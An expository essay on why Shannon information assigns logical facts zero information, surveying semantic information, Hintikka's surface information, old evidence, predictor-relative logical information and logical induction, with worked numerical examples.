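# Information and dependence between logical facts and between agents' beliefs

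## Why Shannon's measure gives logical facts no information

Information theory is the branch of mathematics that measures how much an observer learns from a message or an observation. Claude Shannon founded it in 1948 with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. All its quantities are calculated from a probability distribution, which lists the possible outcomes and the probability of each. A logical fact is a statement or program output that logic or computation alone determines, such as a digit of pi. It has only one possible outcome, so Shannon's formulas give it zero information.

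Mathematicians nevertheless treat logical facts as evidence about one another. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) recall that when Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, they were tempted to become more confident in the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. They ask how much evidence the bound provides for the conjecture. This is a question about an amount of information, and under the standard theory that amount is zero.

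### Entropy and mutual information

When an event of probability p happens, the observer gains log₂(1/p) bits of information. A fair coin toss yields 1 bit, an event of probability 1/8 yields 3 bits, and an event that was certain to happen yields 0 bits. Scarlett (2025), in *CS5275 Lecture 8*, lists the requirements that single out the logarithm, including that the information from independent events should add up.

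The entropy of a quantity X is the average of this figure over the values X might take:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

Shannon proved that, apart from the choice of unit, only this formula meets three conditions: it changes smoothly with the probabilities, it grows with the number of equally likely outcomes, and splitting a choice into two successive choices leaves the total unchanged. The measure is largest when all outcomes are equally likely and zero only "when we are certain of the outcome". Shannon did not need to specify who "we" are, because in his telephone and telegraph problems the receiver's uncertainty matches the statistics of the source.

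Two quantities together have a joint entropy, and each has a conditional entropy given the other, which is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after one learns X:

H(X,Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ (1/p(x,y))

H(Y|X) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ (1/p(y|x))

Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty about one quantity from learning the other:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

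The sum on the right compares the joint distribution with the one that would hold if X and Y were independent. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare credit this way of defining the measure to Fano. Several laws follow from the definitions:

- Symmetry: I(X;Y) = I(Y;X).
- Non-negativity: I(X;Y) ≥ 0, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are independent.
- Chain rule: H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X), and likewise I(X₁,X₂;Y) = I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y|X₁).
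- Data processing inequality: if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), so processing data cannot add information.

Mutual information also never exceeds the entropy of either quantity, since learning X cannot remove more uncertainty about Y than there was to begin with.

These statements hold on average, but a single observation can increase uncertainty. In Scarlett's example, X takes a rare value with probability 0.01, and one particular observation raises that probability to 0.5. Uncertainty about X then rises from about 0.08 bits to 1 bit. The non-negativity law still holds because other possible observations offset this increase on average. With a logical fact, other observations are possible only from the perspective of someone who does not yet know the answer.

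### The triviality argument

Let X be the 87,653rd digit of pi, and let Y be anything at all.

1. X has one possible value, call it d. The computation yields d however the world turns out.
2. A reasoner who already knows every consequence of what it knows gives "X = d" probability 1.
3. The entropy of X is then 1 × log₂ 1 = 0.
4. Mutual information lies between zero and the entropy of X, so I(X;Y) = 0.

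The argument holds for any Y, whether it is the next digit, tomorrow's weather or the testimony of someone who has computed X. Background knowledge does not change the result, because a quantity with zero entropy keeps zero entropy whatever else one learns.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, whose assumption philosophers call logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues show why one cannot drop this assumption and keep the rest of probability theory. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose that the digit is a 7. In logic, a true mathematical statement follows from any premise, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", and a reasoner who obeys the laws must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem as early as 1950.

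Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, reaches the same conclusion from three modest conditions on probabilities for mathematical statements. Tautologies have probability 1, equivalent statements have equal probabilities, and P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B) for any statements A and B. Given the axioms, every theorem is equivalent to a tautology and so has probability 1.

A reasoner whose probabilities meet the conditions can still be unsure of statements that the axioms leave open. By a theorem that Yuan attributes to Gaifman, such probabilities correspond to a distribution over models of the axioms, meaning the mathematical structures in which the axioms hold. A statement that the axioms leave open is true in some models and false in others. But the digits of pi are the same in every model, so the reasoner cannot be unsure of them.

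Another argument that logical facts carry zero information does not involve a reasoner. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that information in Shannon's theory comes only from random variables, so an object that is not random contains none. A program that runs on a fixed input without random numbers always gives the same output, and running it for longer adds no information, because a deterministic step never increases entropy. They use AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned from the rules of its games and no human data, to show what this leaves out. Because the rules and the learning algorithm are both short to describe, Shannon's measure appears to imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, even though the trained model is large and plays better than any human.

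### Two conjectures and 0.28 bits

The formulas work perfectly well for someone who is not omniscient. Take a reasoner who is unsure of two conjectures, A and B, and suspects that they stand or fall together. Its probabilities are:

| | B true | B false |
|---|---|---|
| A true | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| A false | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each conjecture on its own has probability 0.5 and therefore an entropy of 1 bit. If the reasoner learns that A is true, its probability for B rises to 0.8. If it learns that A is false, its probability for B falls to 0.2. Either way the entropy of B drops to 0.8 log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 log₂(1/0.2), about 0.72 bits. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.28 bits. (Scarlett works the same sum in general form for a random bit and a copy that flips with some probability, here 0.2.)

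If someone proves both conjectures, all the probability moves into the top left cell, and both entropies and the mutual information fall to zero. A proof of A alone is enough, because it brings the entropy of A to zero and the mutual information cannot exceed that entropy. The mutual information is then zero while B is still open, even though the reasoner has just used A to become more confident of B.

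The 0.28 bits measured the reasoner's own opinion of how A and B are related. More exactly, the figure is the average amount by which the reasoner expects its uncertainty about one to shrink on learning the other. It cannot describe a frequency, because A and B had their truth values all along and there is no population of worlds in which A holds half the time. A second reasoner who puts 0.25 in each cell gets 0 bits for the same two conjectures, and a third who splits its probability equally between "both true" and "both false" gets 1 bit. Nothing in Shannon's formulas favours one of the three over the others. The figure also doesn't show whether the reasoner's opinion was a good one, or whether anything in the mathematics, such as a lemma that both proofs need, connects A to B and still does so once the proofs are known.

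Mathematicians have been in roughly this position. In a comment on Yuan's article, the philosopher David Corfield quotes the mathematician John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about three-dimensional spaces. According to Morgan, experts had no consensus on it until William Thurston showed that it was part of a much broader claim, the Geometrization conjecture. Thurston's evidence for the broader claim had no direct bearing on Poincaré's, but experts then came to agree that both were true. Grigori Perelman has since proved both, so a reasoner who knows his results now calculates zero bits of mutual information between them. But the Geometrization conjecture does imply the Poincaré conjecture, so it would be odd to conclude that the experts of the 1980s were responding to no real connection between the two.

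### Logical uncertainty

The table represents logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not worked out. *Logical Uncertainty*, a reference entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, also describes it as "uncertainty about computations". Yuan's example is the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi. Nobody can compute it in a reasonable time, and most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10, even though no randomness is involved and nobody has proved that the digits of pi occur equally often in the long run.

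With those probabilities, the digit has an entropy of log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, and learning whether it is odd or even would supply 1 bit. These figures are sensible and obey all of Shannon's laws. Yuan gives another example in which the probabilities have more structure. Before any division tests, a reasonable estimate of the probability that a large number N is prime is 1/ln N. Learning that 3 does not divide N should raise that estimate by half, so one logical fact changes the probability of another by an amount we can calculate.

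Logical uncertainty can be resolved by thinking, whereas ordinary uncertainty requires new observations. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a computer with an input wire and an output wire, running an algorithm that we know. We might be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss we did not see, and we cannot find out how the coin landed by thinking. Or we might be unsure because the machine computes the parity of a distant digit of pi, which we could work out by thinking alone. Bayes' theorem describes how to update our beliefs when we observe the coin, but not when we work out the digit, because working it out involves no new observation.

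Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of personal probability, saw that the gap has practical consequences. Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi would need to compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without paradox. Hacking took up the question and regarded the difficulty as entirely general.

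One repair is to enforce the rule about implications only after the reasoner has proved the implication. Garrabrant and colleagues note that Hacking and others have proposed versions of this. They object that it leaves open which probabilities the reasoner should have before the proof, the only time a table like the one above is useful. Their algorithm, the logical inductor, is an attempt to provide those probabilities.

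### Beliefs as outputs of computations

The same problem affects information about agents' beliefs if the agents compute those beliefs. Suppose that an agent is a deterministic program and that we know its code and inputs. The probability it gives to the Riemann hypothesis after a million steps is then the output of a computation, as fixed as any digit of pi. Garrabrant and colleagues treat beliefs this way. Their algorithm assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities as well as to statements about primes. For an omniscient reasoner, every such belief has zero entropy. The mutual information between the answers of two copies of the same program with the same input is therefore zero, even though the copies must agree.

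If we do not know which program an agent runs, and so are unsure what it believes, its belief has positive entropy for us. It may then share information with the belief of a second agent built by the same developers. But the mutual information between a belief and the logical fact it concerns is still zero, because the fact has zero entropy. For a fixed sum, the mutual information between a calculator's output and the correct answer is therefore zero whether the calculator is flawless or broken.

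A common way around this is to draw the sum at random from a large set. The right answer and the calculator's display then both vary, and a reliable calculator's display shares many bits with the right answer, while a broken one's shares few. This measures reliability over a set of questions well, but the number depends on how one draws the questions, and a single open problem such as the Riemann hypothesis does not come with a set to draw from.

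### Five positions

Several separate literatures respond to the fact that Shannon's measure gives logical facts zero information. One tradition in philosophy accepts this result. On the view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information* calls information-as-range, gaining information means narrowing a range of possibilities, and a logical truth narrows nothing because it holds in all of them. Some researchers on logical uncertainty replace the omniscient reasoner with a predictor, an algorithm with limited computing time. They count as logical information the change in the predictor's probabilities for one computation when it receives the result of another, though this work is still largely a sketch. In machine learning, Finzi and colleagues and others ask how much a whole class of observers with limited means can extract from data. Algorithmic information theory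 replaces probabilities with the Kolmogorov complexity of a string, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. One string is then informative about another if having it allows a shorter program for the other. Finally, some decision theorists look at how results come about and call two systems subjunctively dependent when the same computation determines the behaviour of both, whether or not anyone is uncertain about that computation.

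## The view that logical truths carry no information, and its critics in philosophy

*An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (Carnap and Bar-Hillel 1952) accepts that logical truths carry no information. Shannon had set the meaning of messages aside as irrelevant to engineering, but Carnap and Bar-Hillel wanted to measure what a sentence asserts. They derive the view from the principle that one sentence contains the information in another exactly when the first implies the second. A tautology is a sentence that is true in every possible state of the world, such as "it is raining or it is not raining". Every sentence implies every tautology, so "it is raining" and "it is not raining" would both contain any information a tautology carried. But these two sentences have no factual claim in common, so the tautology carries no information.

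### Two measures of content

Their running example is a census that records whether each inhabitant of a small community is male or female and young or old. With only one inhabitant, the language has two atomic sentences, "the inhabitant is male" and "the inhabitant is young", and the community can be in four states. Carnap and Bar-Hillel give each state a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The logical probability m(s) of a sentence s is the total weight of the states in which s is true. They then define two measures of content:

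cont(s) = 1 − m(s)

inf(s) = log₂ (1/m(s))

The first is the total weight of the states that s rules out. The second has the same form as Shannon's formula for a single event, with logical probability in place of frequency. If each of the four states has weight 1/4, the values are:

| Sentence | States ruled out | cont | inf (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male or not male | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Male or young | 1 | 0.25 | 0.415 |
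| Male | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Male and young | 3 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Male and not male | 4 | 1 | infinite |

The contradiction scores highest because it rules out every state, including the actual one. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accept this result too. They are measuring how much a sentence asserts, whether or not it is true. They remark that a contradiction is "too informative to be true". Luciano Floridi later proposed a theory on which contradictions score 0. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his reason was that information has to help us narrow down which possible world is the actual one. Tautologies don't do that either, so they still score 0.

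Cont and inf add up differently. Suppose someone learns that the inhabitant is male and then that the inhabitant is young. The two facts are independent, yet the first adds 0.5 to cont and the second only 0.25. With inf, each adds 1 bit. But the inf of two sentences together can be much higher than the sum of their separate values. Suppose an object has one of 64 equally likely properties. Two sentences each narrow these to 32, and only one property is on both lists. Each sentence carries 1 bit, but together they identify the property and carry 6 bits. Carnap and Bar-Hillel conclude that our intuitions about amounts of information conflict, and they keep both measures.

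On either measure, the information that a sentence j adds to a sentence i is the content of "i and j" minus the content of i. If i implies j, "i and j" rules out the same states as i, so the difference is zero. The conclusion of a valid argument therefore never adds information to its premises.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel also define a measure of dependence between two questions, called the amount of specification. When based on inf, it is mutual information calculated from logical probabilities. In their example, Jones is bright, average or dull with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. A rather poor intelligence test is expected to reduce this by 0.25 bits.

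These amounts depend on how one weights the states. If all states have equal weight, learning that one inhabitant is male doesn't change the probability that the next is male. Under another weighting, to which they give a special status, learning this raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.6, which amounts to about 0.03 bits of mutual information. But under every weighting, logical facts have zero information and zero mutual information, since they hold in all the states. A measure of logical dependence would need a larger set of states, including some where the logical facts are false.

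### The ideal receiver

Carnap and Bar-Hillel say that "17 × 19 = 323" carries no semantic information. For someone who already has the axioms of geometry, the theorem that the three medians of a triangle meet in one point carries none either. They add that, in another good sense of "amount of information", such sentences may be highly informative to some people, and they call this psychological information. Semantic information is what a sentence would carry for an "ideal" receiver, who has a perfect memory and knows all of logic and mathematics. They compare this idealization to the ideal gas in physics, which no actual gas matches but which is still a useful model.

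The distinction between what a sentence asserts and how much it surprises someone is a reasonable one. A sentence asserts the same thing whoever reads it, but how much a theorem surprises a reader depends on what that reader has already worked out. Also, a census taker who proves a theorem learns nothing new about the inhabitants.

The ideal receiver is also a workable assumption in engineering. Saz and Fekri (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Semantic Communication for Logical Decision Making*, use cont to decide which observations vehicles should share when they cannot transmit all their sensor data. In a simulated city, this worked better than choosing observations at random, especially when the vehicles could send very little. Saz and Fekri also define a mutual information based on cont, which has the same form as Shannon's but can be positive for independent questions. In the census example,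 each of the two atomic questions has an average cont of 1/2 and the pair has 3/4, so the formula gives 1/2 + 1/2 − 3/4 = 1/4, whereas Shannon's measure gives 0 because the questions are independent. Carnap and Bar-Hillel state that their own measure of dependence is zero exactly when the questions are independent, but this is true only of the version based on inf.

*Towards a Unification of Logic and Information Theory* (Lastras, Trager and colleagues, 2025) studies how few bits a sender, Alice, can send so that a receiver, Bob, can deduce a certain sentence. In the simplest case Bob should be able to infer exactly what Alice can, so he has to find out which set of states her sentence leaves open. The paper therefore assigns probabilities to sets of states, whereas inf uses probabilities of single states. The census example has 16 such sets. If all of them are equally likely, every message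 takes 4 bits. This includes a tautology, because Bob still has to learn that Alice has nothing to report, which is a fact about her and not about logic.

Both systems assume that deduction takes no effort, which is a large assumption even for simple languages. Saz and Fekri give a bound under which a language with a single two-place relation, such as "is to the left of", has up to 65,536 complete descriptions of the kinds of things that exist. With two such relations, the bound is 2 to the power 65,536.

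### The scandal of deduction

If valid inference never adds information, it is unclear why anyone should bother to prove theorems. In 1934 Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel called this a paradox, since an inference is invalid if its premises do not contain the conclusion and useless if they do. The logician Jaakko Hintikka later called it the scandal of deduction, after C. D. Broad's remark that the unsolved problems of induction were a scandal of philosophy. *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2008) quotes a passage in which Hintikka imagines a clever freshman who has just heard that logical truths have no empirical content. The freshman asks in what sense deductive reasoning does give us new information, since logic and mathematics would have no point if it gave none.

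One reply is that the novelty is only psychological. Carl Hempel argued in 1945 that a theorem asserts nothing beyond its axioms, though we may not have noticed that the axioms contained it. Sagüillo (2014), in *Hintikka on Information and Deduction*, argues more carefully that the premises contain the conclusion whether or not anyone knows it, and that a person comes to know it by carrying out the deduction. On this account, Cohen and Nagel's paradox comes from confusing the relation between the sentences with a person's knowledge of that relation. This seems right, and it removes the contradiction, but it doesn't explain how much a person learns from a proof or why we learn more from some proofs than from others.

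Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that in a suitable notation we could see by inspection that a conclusion follows. For propositional logic, which deals only with "and", "or", "not" and "if", a truth table is such a notation. It lists every combination of truth and falsity for the atomic sentences, and an argument is valid if the conclusion is true in every row where all the premises are. But the table for 100 atomic sentences has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, about 10³⁰, which is too many for anyone to inspect. For first-order logic, which adds "all", "some" and relations between things, no algorithm can decide for every argument whether it is valid. Hintikka objected that this makes the standard measure of information nearly absurd, since we could not always find out, even in principle, how much information we have.

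### Surface information

Hintikka's solution was to count some possibilities that logic has already excluded. As he explains in *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics*, a sentence does not always show which alternatives it rules out. Some of the possibilities it seems to leave open are only apparent, and we can discard them only by inference. Surface information counts these apparent possibilities. Depth information, which is the same as Carnap and Bar-Hillel's semantic information, leaves them out, and deduction never increases it.

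The barber puzzle illustrates what an apparent possibility is. In a certain town, the barber, who lives there, shaves all the townspeople who do not shave themselves, and nobody else. Does he shave himself? Either answer implies its opposite, so no such town can exist, but it still seems possible to someone who hasn't asked the question.

The possibilities in Hintikka's theory, called constituents, each describe a kind of world by the kinds of individuals it contains and the relations between them. A contradiction in such a description may become apparent only when one considers more individuals at once, much as a geometer may have to add a line to a figure to prove something about it. The description is then ruled out, and its weight is divided among the remaining ones.

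A simplified count shows how surface information can grow. Suppose there are eight apparent possibilities of equal weight and a premise leaves four of them open, so it carries log₂ (8/4) = 1 bit. A deduction then shows that two of those four are contradictory. Six possibilities remain, of which the premise leaves two open, so its surface information rises to log₂ (6/2), or about 1.58 bits, without any change to the premise or any new observation.

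Surface information can be calculated, and unlike the psychological reply it measures how much a deduction achieves. Its main weakness is that only some deductions in first-order logic increase it. Deductions in propositional logic never do, nor do those in the part of first-order logic that deals only with properties of single things. Hintikka accepted this because a mechanical procedure can settle every propositional argument. But such a procedure may take longer than anyone can wait, as the truth table with 100 atomic sentences does. To measure dependence between logical facts in general, surface information would have to count apparent possibilities in propositional logic too. It would also need a justified way to weight them, since the 1.58 bits in the example came from weighting all the possibilities equally.

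### Depth of reasoning

D'Agostino and Floridi focus on propositional logic because Hintikka's theory assigns no information to its truths. According to a well-known conjecture in complexity theory, no procedure can determine whether each propositional argument is valid in a feasible amount of time. D'Agostino and Floridi ask how the premises can contain the conclusion if we have no feasible way to extract it.

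Their answer relies on what they call virtual information, meaning assumptions that are not in the premises but that a reasoner has to make temporarily to reach the conclusion. For example, if we know that Ann or Bob is coming to a party, and that either Ann is coming or Bob is not, it follows that Ann is coming. But to show this, we have to suppose that she is not. The first premise then implies that Bob is coming and the second that he isn't, so the supposition must be false. By contrast, if we know that Ann or Bob is coming and that Ann is not, we can conclude that Bob is coming without supposing anything.

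D'Agostino and Floridi grade inferences by how deeply such suppositions have to be nested. The argument about Bob has depth 0, and they regard arguments of this depth as the only truly uninformative ones. The argument that Ann is coming has depth 1. If we had to make a second supposition while the first was still in force, the depth would be 2. For any fixed maximum depth, a computer can check whether a conclusion follows in a time that grows as a power of the length of the problem, which is the square at depth 0. The time needed rises with each level, and with no limit on depth, the levels together cover all of classical propositional logic.

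Depth ties the informativeness of an inference to the work needed to make it, and it applies exactly where Hintikka's measure gives zero. But depth ranks inferences by difficulty and doesn't measure how much information they give. An argument of depth 1 may confirm something we were almost sure of or overturn what we believed. Depth also doesn't apply to evidence that falls short of proof, as when one conjecture makes another more likely without implying it. Measuring that evidence would require assigning probabilities to the states that a reasoner limited to a given depth cannot yet exclude.

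### Old evidence

Philosophers of science met the same difficulty in a different form. On the usual Bayesian account, evidence E supports a hypothesis H if learning E raises the probability of H. In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), Clark Glymour pointed out that this fails when scientists already know E. If P(E) = 1, then P(H|E) = P(H), so E cannot support any hypothesis. Yet old evidence often seems to support new theories. Astronomers had known since 1859 that the point at which Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory could explain. When Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for the difference, physicists took this as strong support for his theory.

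Daniel Garber replied in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) that Einstein's 1915 discovery was the logical fact that H entails E. Call this T. A logically omniscient reasoner gives T probability 1 from the start, so it cannot learn T either. Garber therefore dropped part of the assumption of omniscience, as I. J. Good had done with his "dynamic probability", which can change through thinking alone. Garber's reasoner treats "H entails E" as a new atomic sentence with no internal structure. The only special rule for such sentences is that P(H and E and T) = P(H and T), so anyone certain of H and T is also certain of E. Garber proved that a reasoner can obey this rule and still be unsure of T.

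Suppose that a physicist in 1915 is certain of E and has the following probabilities for H and T:

| | T true | T false |
|---|---|---|
| H true | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| H false | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The probability of H is 0.3 before the calculation and 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 after it, and the mutual information between H and T is about 0.09 bits. So in Garber's approach, a logical fact does carry some information about a scientific theory. This requires assigning positive probability to states in which T is false, even though these are impossible if T is true.

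The amount, however, depends entirely on the numbers in the table, and Garber's rule barely constrains them. Since the physicist is certain of E, the rule holds whatever the numbers are. Another physicist could have 0.1 and 0.2 in the top row and 0.3 and 0.4 in the bottom row, and then discovering that general relativity explains Mercury's orbit would lower the theory's probability from 0.3 to 0.25. Garber showed that learning T can support H, but he did not show that it should, or by how much.

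Garber's reasoner is also still omniscient about propositional logic, so it gains nothing from the deductions that D'Agostino and Floridi grade. And once the physicist has proved T, the mutual information falls to zero, as it did for the two conjectures. Physicists today have known both E and T since they were students, yet they still count Mercury's orbit as evidence for general relativity. A measure of how strong that evidence is would have to use the probabilities of someone who has not yet done the calculation, and it would need a principled way to choose them.

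## Information relative to a predictor with limited computing time

I. J. Good's dynamic probabilities, which change through thinking alone, offer one way to measure what a reasoner learns by working something out. Good discussed this use in *Dynamic Probability, Computer Chess, and the Measurement of Knowledge* (1977). Chess is a useful example because the rules and the current position already determine whether White can force a win. A player who analyses the position observes nothing new but may still change her mind about the result.

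Suppose a chess player's probability that White can force a win rises from 0.5 to 0.9 after an hour of analysis. If White can force a win, she has gained log₂ (0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. If White cannot, her probability for the truth has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, and she has lost about 2.32 bits.

These figures measure the total effect of an hour's thought. To measure how much a reasoner learns about a logical fact Y from knowing another fact X, we need to compare two reasoners who differ only in whether they know X.

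### A predictor and its knowledge base

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen sketched such a comparison in *Speculations on information under logical uncertainty* (TsviBT, 2016), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. He warns at the start, "I don't think this works as stated", and lists the proposal's defects. The post contains no theorems.

The proposal starts from a predictor P, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to the outputs of computations. The predictor has a knowledge base K, a list of computation results. Every computation comes with a running time and a finite list of possible outputs, which excludes programs that might run forever. P(Y|K) is the distribution the predictor assigns to the output of computation Y when its knowledge base is K.

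Suppose that K contains neither X nor Y, and that X outputs x. We run the predictor on Y twice, once with K and once with "X = x" added to K. The logical information that X carries about Y is the amount by which P(Y|K ∪ {X = x}) differs from P(Y|K). Although the notation resembles conditional probability, K is an input to an algorithm, which may use its computing time quite differently when K is longer.

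TsviBT doesn't settle on one measure of the difference. If p is the old distribution for Y and q the new one, his candidates are:

- the drop in entropy from p to q;
- the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ q(y) log₂ (q(y)/p(y));
- the total variation, which is the amount of probability that moves from some outputs to others;
- the change in the probability of Y's true output;
- the expected change in any of these, averaged over the outputs that X might have, with the weights P(X|K).

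The choice between the candidates matters, so the table compares them in three cases for a computation with two possible outputs. The columns give the predictor's probability for the true output before and after it receives X.

| | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in entropy (bits) | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
| KL divergence (bits) | 0.28 | 1.2 | 0.28 |
| Total variation | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
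| Gain on the true output (bits) | 0.68 | 2 | −1.32 |

If a predictor's probability for the true output rises from 0.2 to 0.8, its prediction reverses but its entropy stays the same. A drop from 0.5 to 0.2 makes the prediction worse, but only the gain on the true output shows this, and we can calculate that gain only once we know Y.

The expected change doesn't require us to know X or Y in advance. In ordinary probability theory, the expected drop in entropy and the expected KL divergence both equal the mutual information. They can differ for a predictor, because the definition allows it to move from 0.2 to 0.8 whichever output we give it for X, which leaves the entropy unchanged but makes the KL divergence positive. The expected change also requires us to give the predictor outputs that X does not produce, and it is unclear how a good predictor should respond to those.

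The definition relies on P being a good predictor. Roughly, TsviBT wants P to use the result of X whenever this reliably helps it predict Y faster or more accurately, and to do so for many different knowledge bases.

### Two hard bits and their exclusive or

His main example uses two long, unrelated computations, X and Y, which each output 0 or 1. A third computation, Z, contains the code of both and outputs their exclusive or, which is 1 if the two outputs differ and 0 if they match. At first the predictor gives each of the three computations a probability of 0.5 of outputting 1, and treats X and Y as independent. Suppose X and Y both output 1, so Z outputs 0.

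In Shannon's theory, Y carries no information about Z. The four combinations of X and Y have probability 0.25 each, and if we learn that Y is 1, Z is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Once we know Y, learning X gives us a full bit about Z.

To predict Z from scratch, a predictor with limited time has to guess the results of two hard computations. If its knowledge base contains the output of Y, it can spend all its time on X. TsviBT supposes it might then assign a probability of 0.8 to the true value of Z. Measured by the drop in entropy, Y carries about 0.28 bits of logical information about Z. He considers this difference from Shannon's theory desirable, which seems reasonable, since receiving Y leaves less work for anyone who wants to know Z.

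The two conjectures A and B also shared 0.28 bits, but there the reasoner conditioned a fixed table of probabilities. No such table could produce the result for Y and Z. Given that Y is 1, "Z is 0" and "X is 1" are equivalent, so any single probability distribution would have to give them the same probability. The predictor gives "Z is 0" a probability of 0.8 but still gives "X is 1" a probability of 0.5, because knowing Y doesn't help it with an unrelated computation.

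This happens because the predictor has more time for one question than for the other. TsviBT assumes something like twice the time for twice the code, so a question about X gets one unit of time and a question about Z gets two. The predictor has to divide those two units between X and Y unless it is given the output of Y, in which case it can spend both on X.

The 0.28 bits therefore measure how much a second unit of time on X improves the prediction. If we gave the predictor two units to work on X, it would presumably reach 0.8 without knowing Y. The amount also depends on how much time the predictor has. If two units are too few to make progress on X, Y carries 0 bits about Z. If one unit is enough to compute X or Y exactly, the predictor already knows Z, so Y again carries 0 bits.

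### Problems with the knowledge base

A longer knowledge base causes a similar problem. The predictor needs time to read it, so we have to allow more time as it grows, even if most of the entries are irrelevant to Y. Suppose Y takes an hour to compute and we allow one minute for each entry. With 60 entries, the predictor can ignore them and compute Y, and then nothing appears to be informative about Y. TsviBT calls this a serious problem, though he thinks there may be some clever way to process the entries beforehand.

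The way we choose the entries can also reveal Y. Suppose someone computes Y, finds that it is 7, and then looks through the results of an unrelated computation for a 7 to add to the list. That result has no connection with Y, but a predictor that knows how people choose entries could learn a lot about Y from seeing it in the list. For us to measure only what the result itself contributes, the predictor would have to ignore that someone chose to show it. TsviBT doubts that a good predictor should do this.

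Observations of the physical world can also carry information about computations. If a nearby computer has just run Y, we can learn the output by looking at its screen. We can also learn it from the answer that another person or program gives after working on the problem. TsviBT concludes that a good theory would have to measure "total information" and use a predictor that handles observations as well as computations. The predictor could do this by treating observations as logical statements about the state of its sensors. Its knowledge base could then include other agents' beliefs as logical statements, in the same form as the digits of pi.

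### Betting on logical sentences

The proposal leaves open which predictor to use. One candidate is the logical inductor, which Benson-Tilsen and his co-authors presented later in 2016. A shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), explains the idea in terms of a stock market. A share in a logical sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's probabilities are the prices at which it has to buy and sell shares. If it gives a sentence a probability of 50% on day n, anyone can buy or sell shares in that sentence for 50 cents that day.

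The definition uses a deductive process, which publishes theorems day by day, and a set of traders. In the standard example, by day n the deductive process has published every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. A trader buys and sells based on each day's prices, and must compute its strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

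We cannot know what a trader's shares are worth while the sentences are undecided, so the definition considers every value they might have. Let Dₙ be the theorems published by day n, and let W be any assignment of true and false to the sentences that fits Dₙ and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Let Tᵢ be the trades made on day i. A trader exploits the market if the set of values

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W fits Dₙ }

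has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader risks a limited amount and can win an unlimited amount. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

For example, a market that priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day would fail this test. A trader could buy one share a day and would gain 50 cents on each new share once the deductive process had published the theorem. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B is. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5. Once "A or B" is published, the shares are worth at least $10 on every remaining truth assignment.

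The criterion relaxes a requirement from an older argument for the laws of probability. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that if a reasoner's probabilities break these laws, a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But a bookmaker who knows a logical fact that the reasoner doesn't know can do the same, so only a reasoner that knows every logical fact is safe. Logical induction protects the reasoner only against bookmakers who have limited computing time and take limited risks.

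Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet the criterion. Oscar Cunningham explains in a comment on Yuan's article that the algorithm combines all the traders into one large trader and finds prices at which this trader buys and sells nothing. Such prices exist because each trader must adjust its orders smoothly as prices change. Without this rule, a sentence such as "my price today is below 50 cents" would have no stable price. The algorithm is far too slow to use in practice, and its inventors describe its value as theoretical.

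### What the criterion guarantees

The price a logical inductor gives each sentence converges over the days, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. In the limit, every theorem has probability 1, and sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Every digit of pi therefore has zero entropy in the limit and shares no information with anything, just as it does for an omniscient reasoner. A logical inductor can assign positive information to such facts only on finite days, while it is still unsure of them.

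Suppose a quick method produces an endless list of theorems that take longer and longer to prove. A logical inductor learns to give the nth theorem a probability close to 1 by day n, even if the deductive process won't prove it until much later. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked some of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims and came to trust the rest. In this sense, logical facts that have been proved become evidence for others of the same kind.

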